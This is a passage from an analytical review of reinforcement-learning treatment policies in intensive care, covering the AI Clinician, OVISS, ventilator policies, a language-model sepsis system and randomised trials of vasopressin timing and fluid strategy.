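| A treatment that nobody gives in that state | No | A trial, or excluding the treatment |
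| A value model too simple for the patients | Only partly | A more flexible model |
| Reasons for treatment missing from the records | No | Recording them, or randomising |
| A reward that omits an important harm | No | Clinicians' review of the reward |
| Measurements and treatments in the wrong time order | No | Using the actual times |
| Different patients or practice at another hospital | No | Data from that hospital |

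Cautious learning algorithms still need these remedies. Zhao notes that even conservative Q-learning cannot recover a treatment effect that the data do not identify.

### Guidelines and the PROP-RL pipeline

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a short commentary for clinicians, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) suggest that readers of such studies ask whether the algorithm had all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients effectively supported the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future. Because the ESS is larger when a policy resembles usual care, they expect the method to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The 2018 study had already advised researchers to limit policies to treatments that clinicians gave often enough to evaluate, and to involve clinicians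 at every stage.

Rhee turns this advice into a six-step checklist with numerical thresholds. The steps are to run fitted Q-evaluation, check that the ESS is at least 10% of the sample, test for hidden confounding, adjust the reward for baseline severity, confirm the results with methods other than reinforcement learning, and check that they are stable across subgroups. None of the three widely cited clinical studies Rhee checked reported fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee developed the checklist on a single stroke registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere.

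Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, with evaluation in mind from the start. Their procedure, PROP-RL, decides each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. They used 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen soon after admission, not all of them in intensive care. They developed the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

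The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the development data into training and validation groups in ten different ways.
2. Group patients into states, trying between 20 and 160 states and several versions of the grouping.
3. Estimate how often clinicians gave the drug in each state.
4. Train policies with restrictions on unusual treatments, choose the settings that do well across the ten splits, and retrain on all the development data.
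5. Score the final policy once on the 2019 stays.

The repeated splits address a problem that Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated in 2018. They grouped patients with sepsis into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the original one on 26% of treatment choices.

Deferral is the most important element of PROP-RL. In states where neither option appears to change the outcome much, the policy leaves the decision to the clinician. The final policy deferred in 36 of its 60 states. Deferral also helps the evaluation, because every patient has a ratio of exactly 1 in states where the policy copies the clinicians, so those days do not reduce the effective sample size (ESS). With two options and at most eight days, the ESS was 3,168 of 6,805 patients, or 47%. When Lee and colleagues removed deferral, no candidate policy reached their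 minimum ESS of 10% of the validation group.

The policy's estimated mortality on the test stays was 5.7%, against 6.2% for the clinicians, a difference of 0.5 percentage points (95% interval from just below zero to 1.1). The effect was larger in two states where the policy always recommended the drug but clinicians gave it only about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 patients who passed through those states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the clinicians, with an effective sample size of 550. Three other evaluation methods gave similar improvements.

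A large ESS makes these figures more precise, but Lee and colleagues stress that unrecorded factors may still confound them. Patients in the two states were slightly older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain why clinicians hesitated to give a diuretic. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, and the records did not capture that impression, the treated patients would have survived more often even if the drug had no effect.

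## Retrospective studies of sepsis, vasopressin and ventilation policies

PROP-RL makes one yes-or-no decision a day and often leaves it to the clinician. The AI Clinician's results are much harder to check because it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours and always recommends one. Within five months of the AI Clinician's publication in October 2018, more than a dozen research papers had used its sepsis dataset. Later studies applied similar methods to a single drug, vasopressin, and to mechanical ventilator settings.

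### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed the policy on 17,083 admissions with sepsis in MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from the separate Philips eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which covers 459 intensive care units in the United States. They excluded 331 of those units because their staff had recorded fluids or vasopressors too rarely. In MIMIC-III, 18.9% of the patients died within 90 days, and in eRI, 16.4% died in hospital.

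Each record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps and contained 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, chronic illnesses and treatments. A clustering algorithm sorted the training patients' four-hour steps into 750 groups by similarity. The group number is the patient's state, so the policy recommends the same treatment for everyone in a group. More groups would have described patients in finer detail but left many groups nearly empty. Even with 750, the data from the 13,666 training patients contain only about ten steps, on average, for each combination of state and treatment.

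The treatment at each four-hour step was the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues divided each into five levels. The first level was zero, and the other four each held a quarter of the nonzero doses that clinicians gave.

| Level | Fluid in four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (micrograms of norepinephrine or equivalent per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
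| 2 | 1 to 50 | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50 to 180 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 4 | 180 to 530 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| 5 | More than 530 | More than 0.45 |

The highest fluid level includes both 600 ml and the 2.1 litres that guidelines suggest as first fluid for a 70 kg person, although the two doses may have very different effects.

The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards in between and a discount factor of 0.99. To estimate transition probabilities, the team counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limits the policy to treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. Policy iteration then started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to its best treatment and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing.

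The team also tested one consequence of the Markov assumption, that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the patient has been in it. If this holds, the number of patients still in the state should shrink by the same proportion at every step. The data fitted this pattern in nearly all states. A state can pass this test and still group together patients whose futures differ, because the test covers only the time spent in the state, not how the patient arrived there.

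Komorowski and colleagues also tried to remove patients from whom staff had withdrawn treatment. The databases did not label these cases, so the researchers excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the record and died within the next 24 hours. That rule may also have removed patients who died because staff stopped vasopressors too early, a mistake a policy should learn to avoid.

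They repeated the procedure 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the policy whose score on held-out MIMIC-III patients had the highest lower confidence limit. On the eRI patients, weighted importance sampling gave this policy a median score of 84.5 and the clinicians 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Clinicians gave a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have given one 30% of the time. The clinicians' vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time and their fluid volume 36% of the time. Where the vasopressor dose differed, clinicians had given less in 75% of cases. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones and rose as doses went further above or below them.

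The learned policy's scores are too high to take literally. If records in eRI were about as long as those in MIMIC-III, which averaged 14.4 steps, a policy under which every patient survived would score about 87 after discounting. The learned policy's score of 84.5 would then imply that fewer than 2% of patients would die. The same calculation for the clinicians' score gives about 17%, close to the mortality that occurred. Komorowski and colleagues note that every new treatment tried in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to lower sepsis mortality, so better dosing of two old treatments is very unlikely to lower it from 16% to 2%.

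A small number of patients probably determined the score. If clinicians had given the recommended combination half the time, a high estimate given how rarely the fluid volume matched, one patient in 16,384 would have matched at all 14 steps, or about five of the 79,073. The policy's score had an interquartile range of 84.3 to 87.7, and a single survivor with a full 18-step record would also score 84.3 (100 × 0.99¹⁷). This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if a few survivors carried nearly all the weight.

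Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's is also weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve of mortality against dose difference for policies that chose treatments at random or never treated anyone.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Four months after the Artificial Intelligence Clinician was published, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged its method, its data and the safety of its advice in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers replied in March 2019 in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

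One objection was that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored better than the clinicians in most of the repeated runs, an absurd result for patients with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this score came only from the healthiest patients, who had received neither treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

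The reply explains the absurd result but doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score is reliable. Patients whose doctors happened to follow a policy can be unusual without being the healthiest. When Gottesman and colleagues examined a similar policy, the patients who counted toward its score had much shorter records than the rest.

Jeter and colleagues also asked whether the model of patients' transitions fitted the data. The developers responded by simulating 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' treatment. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the simulated courses were almost the same length as the real ones. This is good evidence that the model reproduces average results under the care it learned from. The AI Clinician's score depends on what happens under different care, which the simulation didn't test.

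Jeter and colleagues and the system's developers also disagreed about what counts as an error. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues concluded that these patients did not need the system's advice, and worried that it would recommend the drugs to patients with normal blood pressure. The developers objected that this treats doctors' decisions as the correct answer. In their view, many patients might do better on a low dose of vasopressor and less fluid, and most of the recommended doses were below 0.22 micrograms per kg per minute. The records are consistent with both positions, because if clinicians rarely give a vasopressor to patients with normal pressure, there are few examples from which to judge whether it helps or harms them.

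The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy to respond to low blood pressure, usually defined as below 65 mm Hg. The developers pointed to trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels failed to improve survival or even worsened it. Survival at 90 days is closer to what patients care about, but it gives only one result after as many as 18 decisions, so the effect of any one dose is hard to learn.

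Some of the criticism does not hold up. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, which excluded everyone for whom the decision was whether to start a drug. They illustrated the danger with one patient whose blood pressure stayed near 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly raised the vasopressor dose. The developers pointed out that such a course is very unusual and that the recommendations came from a different model. They also corrected an estimate that 83.5% of eRI patients had sepsis. The figure was about 10% when patients without signs of infection were included in the total.

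The developers also acknowledged that four-hour intervals were "quite coarse" and a compromise with the available data. Their graph of mortality against dose averaged the gap between given and recommended doses over a patient's whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. The quality of the eRI data varied, with more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. The developers described the system as a proof of concept that might have learned some wrong decisions and was not ready for clinical use, and safety tests and bedside pilots came later.

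### OVISS and the start of vasopressin

OVISS addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for this decision on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States: 3,056 from MIMIC-IV, 910 from the eICU database and 6,251 from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

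Each record ran in one-hour steps for up to 120 hours, ending earlier if the patient left intensive care or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. The state consisted of baseline characteristics, such as age and chronic illness, and 14 measurements that changed over time, including norepinephrine dose, lactate, SOFA score and fluid received. The only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin, so the rule does not cover the dose or when to stop.

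The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive care clinicians, lists the rewards:

- −20 for death;
- +1 for each hour survived;
- +3 for a fall in SOFA score over the next six hours;
- +1 each for a fall in lactate, a recovery of mean arterial pressure to 65 mm Hg, and a fall in norepinephrine dose.

In an example from The Bottom Line, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours both collect 24 points from the first two rewards. Discounting makes the imbalance worse. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a patient who remains in shock for 120 hours and then dies collects about 70 points for the hours survived and loses only 6 for the death. A patient who recovers and whose record ends after 48 hours collects about 38. A rule trained on these two rewards could favour long stays over quick recoveries, although the other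 rewards partly counteract this.

In the external patients, the rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than received it, and at an earlier stage of illness. The table gives medians except in the first row.

| | Clinicians | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours from onset of shock to start | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
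| SOFA score at start | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at start (mmol/l) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Local habits may account for part of the difference. Clinicians in the California hospitals started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those at UPMC started it at 0.6, so the rule learned from doctors who tended to start early.

The main result is an adjusted odds ratio for in-hospital death of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) in hours when the clinicians' action agreed with the rule. About 41% of the external patients died. If the ratio were a causal effect on the whole group, mortality would fall to about 36%. Agreement was also associated with about half the odds of kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but not with any difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00).

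Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the rule with three simpler ones, which start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/l, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kg per minute, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after onset. Treatment that agreed with any of these was associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' own practice. All three delay vasopressin until a patient is very ill, so they are weak comparators for a rule that gives it to nearly everyone within hours.

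Few patients started vasopressin when the rule recommended it. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and whose clinicians gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. If these 338 were all external patients, as seems likely, they make up less than 4% of the 8,884 for whom the rule recommended the drug. Most agreement must therefore have come from hours when the rule did not recommend vasopressin and clinicians did not give it. Those hours probably came before the rule's trigger, when the patient was less ill. The analysis adjusted for recorded signs of severity, but not for a doctor's impression that a patient was getting worse.

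The result also depended on the design of the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death with agreement |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount factor 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| UPMC patients, adjusted also for features of the unit and hospital | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |
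| Patients whose clinicians started vasopressin within 12 hours | No association |
| Patients for whom the rule never advised vasopressin | No association |

If starting vasopressin earlier saved lives, the benefit should still be visible with two-hour steps, since the patients and deaths are the same, although a less precise analysis can make a result lose significance. The lack of an association among patients who started within 12 hours is also a problem for the rule, which is mainly to start early.

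Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden confounding with an E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1 the formula is

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

Because death was common in these patients, the usual method takes the square root of the odds ratio to approximate a risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, which inverts to 1.11, and the formula then gives the published value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor that raised the risk of death by 46%, and was equally strongly linked to disagreement with the rule, would be enough to explain the association. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result non-significant. The model omitted the source of infection and the time at which staff drained or removed it, and either could plausibly be that strong.

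Two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist, found none, but neither is demanding. The first tested whether agreement predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours, so this test would not detect confounding by severity. The second scored a rule that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and found no significant association with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This treatment is quite similar to what the OVISS rule advises, so it would be unsuitable for a falsification test if early vasopressin prevented deaths.

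The Bottom Line also notes that the learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, had no penalty for treatments that clinicians never gave in a particular state. It adds that the team capped extreme weights in the mortality analysis without showing in the main paper how many, and that the weighted scores came mostly from patients in whom the rule and the clinicians agreed, although advice matters most when they differ. The appraisal still favours testing such a rule in patients, with a human checking each decision. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomised trials. Earlier trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality.

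### Ventilator settings

A mechanical ventilator helps patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own. Clinicians adjust settings that include the tidal volume (the air delivered per breath, in ml per kg of ideal body weight), the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP, which keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths) and the fraction of oxygen in the air. Large breaths and high pressures can injure the lungs, and too much oxygen is toxic. The settings suit reinforcement learning in one respect, since ventilators record them continuously and clinicians can change them at any time.

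In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied the AI Clinician's approach to ventilation. They trained their policy, VentAI, on MIMIC-III, which contained 11,943 episodes of ventilation, and tested it on 25,086 more from the eICU database. They represented the patient's state with 44 variables in four-hour steps. They divided each of the three ventilator settings into seven ranges, giving 7³ = 343 possible actions, almost 14 times as many as the AI Clinician had.

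VentAI scored 83.3 on the MIMIC-III data and 84.1 on the eICU data, compared with 51.1 for clinicians, on a scale where survival again counted +100 and death −100. The size of its advantage depended on how Peine and colleagues scored the clinicians. In one comparison, the best version of the policy scored 42.6 points above the clinicians' estimated value and 22.6 points above their observed performance. The 20-point difference between the two clinician scores is equivalent to 10 percentage points of survival.

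VentAI chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg in roughly half of all decisions, compared with about a sixth for clinicians. It never chose volumes above 15 ml/kg. It also favoured PEEP of 5 to 9 cm of water over lower levels, and used air with more than 55% oxygen 60% less often than clinicians did. Much of this matches earlier trials, which gave solid evidence for limiting tidal volume to about 6 ml/kg in patients with injured lungs. The agreement is reassuring, but it means clinicians have less to gain from the method now. The records were from 2001 to 2012, and Peine and colleagues expect current practice to be closer to VentAI's advice.

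VentAI changed the settings more often than clinicians at every point in the 72 hours. Peine and colleagues present this as a sign of individualised care, and illustrate it with two patients who died. For one of them, clinicians changed the settings five times and VentAI would have done so 25 times. The estimated rewards for the policy's choices were +96 and +98, as if both patients would almost certainly have survived. The records cannot confirm this, because neither patient received those settings. Frequent changes can also occur because several settings have nearly equal estimated values, so that small fluctuations in the measurements are enough to switch the recommendation. Each switch takes staff time.

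VentPilot, published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026, is a recent successor from researchers at Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University. It learns from recorded patient courses and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the evidence in the 2026 Nonalgorithmic essay *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* The study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 used to develop the system, 283 to validate it in Seoul and 1,011 to validate it at Mayo Clinic.

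After weighting to make the groups comparable, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul, the smaller cohort, and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days usually count the days in the first 28 on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with zero for patients who die. A separate fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it used the study's own reward units, so it does not confirm the five-day figure.

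Nonalgorithmic points out that clinicians' settings may match the algorithm's advice more often when a patient is easy to treat. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients whose ventilator settings make no difference to outcomes, 600 have an easy course with 20 ventilator-free days and 400 have a difficult one with 8. If clinicians' settings agree with the policy for 80% of the easy patients and 40% of the difficult ones, patients average 17 ventilator-free days when the settings agree and 12 when they don't.

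| | Easy course | Difficult course | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings agreed with the policy | 480 patients | 160 patients | 17 |
| Settings did not agree | 120 patients | 240 patients | 12 |

The difference is five days, as in Seoul, even though the policy helps nobody. Weighting would remove the difference if the records showed which patients were having an easy course. The records include some of that information, such as oxygen levels, but may not include how strongly a patient is coughing or how well the patient tolerates lighter sedation. The VentPilot researchers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of safety, usability and effect.

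*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is a protocol for a prospective international observational study of adults who need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The main measure is the share of time in which clinicians' settings match the IntelliLung system's recommendations for PEEP, oxygen, breathing rate and either tidal volume or pressure. The researchers will follow patients for 180 days. Prospective data solve some practical problems, because the system has to work with measurements as they arrive. However, agreement is an ambiguous measure, because a system that always agrees with clinicians adds nothing, and disagreement alone does not show which of the two was right.

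### Language models that propose treatments

Policies like these return a dose level, with no account of the clinical picture behind it. The system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a paper from November 2026, uses a language model to give clinicians more to examine. The system, R-LLMC, keeps the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor and its four-hour steps, and reaches a recommendation as follows:

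1. A language model with 4 billion parameters, trained to imitate clinicians, reads the patient's current measurements as labelled text and gives a probability for each of the 25 treatments.
2. The system draws eight candidates at random according to these probabilities.
3. A separate value function, trained on survival, scores the candidates. It gives two estimates for each one, and the system sets aside candidates for which the two differ widely, unless that would leave none.
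4. The system recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value.
5. A second language model writes a rationale for the chosen treatment.

The order matters for testing. A language model that answers in free text does not supply the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs, whereas the probability of each R-LLMC recommendation follows from a formula. If F is the total probability of all treatments ranked no higher than treatment a, including a itself, and F⁻ is the total without a, then with eight draws

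P(a is recommended) = F⁸ − (F⁻)⁸

Suppose the language model gives the usual dose a probability of 60%, a low dose 30% and a high dose 10%, and the value function ranks the high dose first, the usual dose second and the low dose last. The high dose is recommended if it appears in any of the eight draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. The usual dose is recommended 0.9⁸ − 0.3⁸ = 43% of the time, and the low dose almost never. A treatment that clinicians would choose one time in ten thus becomes the most common recommendation. Drawing eight proposals can multiply a treatment's probability by at most eight, so one with a proposal probability of 1% is recommended at most 8% of the time. The proposal step therefore keeps very rare treatments from being recommended often, but the value function can still strongly favour uncommon ones, and any errors it learned from the records can affect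 those recommendations.

The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 500, of whom 15.2% had died. On a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival), a doubly robust estimate put R-LLMC 0.214 ahead of a model of the clinicians' treatment (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken literally, this would raise survival by about 11 percentage points and prevent about 70% of the deaths. An effect at the lower end of the interval would still prevent almost a third. As with the AI Clinician, an effect this large from fluid and vasopressor doses is hard to believe, and suggests that the estimate has bias that the interval does not reflect.

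The language model contributed little to the estimated gain. When the researchers replaced it with a numerical model that imitates clinicians, the results still suggested that the improvement came from the selection step. This is unsurprising, since the language model's text input contains the same 20 variables as the value function's input. Doctors' notes might contain reasons for treatment that the measurements lack, and another system, MORE-CLEAR, uses a language model to add notes to the patient's state. R-LLMC doesn't use notes, so its input does not reduce confounding by indication.

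At a second site, Peking University Third Hospital, the researchers applied the language model unchanged to 571 patients but refitted the value function and the evaluation models on local data. They also reduced the decision to five vasopressor levels. This tests whether the proposals carry over to another hospital, but not whether the complete policy does.

The system writes the rationale after choosing the dose, so the rationale cannot influence the dose. It also does not describe how the system arrived at the dose, as the researchers acknowledge. The second language model was trained to justify treatments that clinicians had given, and it justifies whatever treatment it receives. It would presumably write an equally fluent text for a bad recommendation. Clinicians can use the rationale to check whether the measurements it cites are correct, but it gives them no further evidence that the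 treatment is right.

### The readiness of the field

Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed the field up to March 2022 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, a systematic review published in February 2024. They screened 1,033 articles and included 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers. Thirty of the 36 described prototypes or models, and six were validation studies. All 36 relied on retrospective data and reported that the algorithm outperformed clinicians. The reviewers found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients. They rated the risk of bias as high in all the articles they assessed for it, mainly because of how the studies evaluated their policies.

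Every learned policy outscored clinicians, which is a reason to doubt the scores. The studies differed widely in their states, treatments, rewards and training methods, and some of these choices must have been worse than others. If the scores measured the quality of the policies, at least a few policies should have scored below experienced clinicians. Researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished, or adjusted their designs until the policy came out ahead. The estimators can also favour a learned policy regardless of its quality, as the AI Clinician's near-maximum scores suggest.

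## Randomised trials of treatments the policies favoured

Past records cannot establish whether earlier vasopressin or less fluid saves lives, because doctors chose which patients received them, whereas a randomised trial assigns treatment by chance. Two trials published in 2026 tested strategies in the direction learned policies had favoured. VASSPR compared earlier with later vasopressin, and ARISE FLUIDS compared early vasopressors and little fluid with more fluid. Neither strategy improved survival. The trials did not use learned policies to choose treatment, so they provide only indirect evidence about the policies.

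### Vasopressin timing in VASSPR

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of VASSPR. The trial took place in 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho, ranging from a teaching hospital with 472 beds to a community hospital with 25. It compared starting vasopressin when a patient's dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute with starting it at 0.4. Both strategies used the same vasopressin dose (0.03 units per minute), and both thresholds lay within the range of usual practice.

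The trial randomised hospitals instead of patients. A computer chose each hospital's strategy for its first month, and the hospital then switched every month. This cluster-crossover design compares each hospital with itself, so differences between hospitals in staffing or the kinds of patients admitted largely cancel out. One hospital began in February 2024 and the other 12 in June 2024, and all stopped at the end of July 2025, for a total of 186 hospital-months. Patients kept the strategy in force when their treatment for shock began, even if the hospital switched the next day.

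Staff delivered the strategies through the electronic record. Doctors could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together. The vasopressin order included the month's threshold, and the bedside nurse started vasopressin when the patient reached it. If a doctor ordered a vasopressor for septic shock without vasopressin, a pop-up offered to add it, unless the record showed a condition that might make vasopressin riskier. Doctors could still start vasopressin at another dose or leave it out. The trial enrolled every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock.

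The results appeared in JAMA in October 2026. The news agency Europa Press (2026) reports in *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* that among 3,959 patients the two strategies did not differ significantly in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery over 28 days. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the earlier start. This is plausible because vasopressin narrows the arteries, so the heart has to pump against more resistance. The OVISS reward had no separate term for this harm.

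Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse. The strength of the evidence for this depends on how small a difference the trial could detect. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. Almost twice as many took part, so on the same assumptions the trial could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval around a result of no difference would extend about 3 points either way. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a benefit or harm of one or two points, or 10 to 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, remains possible.

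### VASSPR and the OVISS rule

OVISS recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, while clinicians waited until 0.37. VASSPR compared thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, a wider gap than the one between the OVISS rule and usual care. The difference in actual treatment was probably smaller, because doctors could depart from the assigned strategy and some patients never needed enough norepinephrine to reach either threshold. Peltan and colleagues expected about 30% of patients to stay below 0.1.

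In the retrospective OVISS study, agreement with the rule was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.81. The trial protocol assumed 40% mortality among patients who reach 0.1. By a rough calculation, if the whole association were an effect of earlier vasopressin, mortality would fall to about 35% in this group and by about 3.5 points in the trial overall. A trial of 3,959 patients would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a fall of that size. The null result should lower confidence in the OVISS estimate considerably, but it does not rule it out.

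Before the trial reported, some clinicians had read the retrospective evidence as fairly strong. ICU Management & Practice (2025) argued that the consistency of the benefit across health systems and analytical methods "strengthens the signal that time matters". Consistency is weak support when the studies share a source of bias, as they would if doctors everywhere tended to add vasopressin once patients were deteriorating. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah was more cautious, pointing out in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The article's headline nevertheless presented the association as a reduction in deaths.

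An older randomised trial had also given a reason to try vasopressin early. *Vasopressin versus Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients with Septic Shock* (Russell, Walley and colleagues, 2008) compared the two drugs in 778 patients. Mortality at 28 days was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.26). Among patients with less severe shock, however, 26.5% died on vasopressin and 35.7% on norepinephrine (p = 0.05). These patients were receiving less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, or 0.2 per kg for a 75 kg person. The overall result seemed to hide a benefit for this group. VASSPR's lower-threshold group received vasopressin at this same mild stage, in a trial five times as large, and the trial found no benefit. The comparisons differ, though, because patients in VASSPR's later group could still receive vasopressin if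 their shock worsened.

VASSPR tested a fixed threshold, whereas the OVISS rule also uses lactate, SOFA score and other measurements. A rule that chose well between patients might save lives even if an early start for everyone did not. But the OVISS rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so a fixed early start is a fair approximation to it.

If early vasopressin lowered mortality by 5 percentage points in the 87% of patients the rule selected and the average effect were still zero, it would have to raise mortality by about 33 points in the other 13%. Even if VASSPR missed a true average benefit of 2 points, the harm in the 13% would have to be about 18 points. Harm that large is hard to believe in patients whom a rule left out on the basis of routine measurements.

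The objection still partly holds for timing. The rule chose the hour for each patient, and starting at 0.1 might be too early for some patients who would do best at 0.2. The populations also differ. About 41% of the external OVISS patients died in hospital, while Peltan and colleagues expected 33% of theirs to die within 28 days, and VASSPR included small hospitals whose intensive care specialists work by telemedicine. VASSPR cannot show how the rule would perform in the sickest patients at a large academic centre.

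### Fluid and early vasopressors in ARISE FLUIDS

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. ARISE FLUIDS tested a shift in the same direction at an earlier stage of care. Between October 2021 and November 2025, Peake and colleagues randomised 1,000 adults in emergency departments whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid and whose lactate was above 2 mmol/l. In the vasopressor group, staff stopped resuscitation fluid and started a vasopressor at once, giving small fluid boluses only if the patient showed signs of needing them. In the fluids group, staff gave up to another litre within an hour, then further boluses, and added a vasopressor once they judged that the patient had enough fluid. Staff followed the assigned strategy for 6 to 24 hours, then returned to usual care. The analysis covers the 963 patients for whom the investigators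 obtained consent.

| | Early vasopressors | More fluid | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the first 24 hours, median | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml | 1,108 ml less (850 to 1,395) |
| Vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% | 18.9 points more (13.3 to 24.5) |
| Admission to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% | 8.7 points more (3.0 to 14.3) |
| Days alive and out of hospital by day 90, median | 76 | 76 | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.7) |
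| Death by day 28 | 12.9% | 10.0% | Relative risk 1.29 (0.91 to 1.85) |
| Death by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% | Relative risk 1.14 (0.85 to 1.54) |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% | Relative risk 0.12 (0.03 to 0.39) |

The main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, counts a death as zero days. Because only about 15% of patients died, the median describes a typical survivor and would hardly change if a strategy caused or prevented a few deaths per 100 patients. The mortality figures are more informative but less precise. Applied to the fluids group's 14.4% mortality, the interval for day 90 runs from about 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 8 more.

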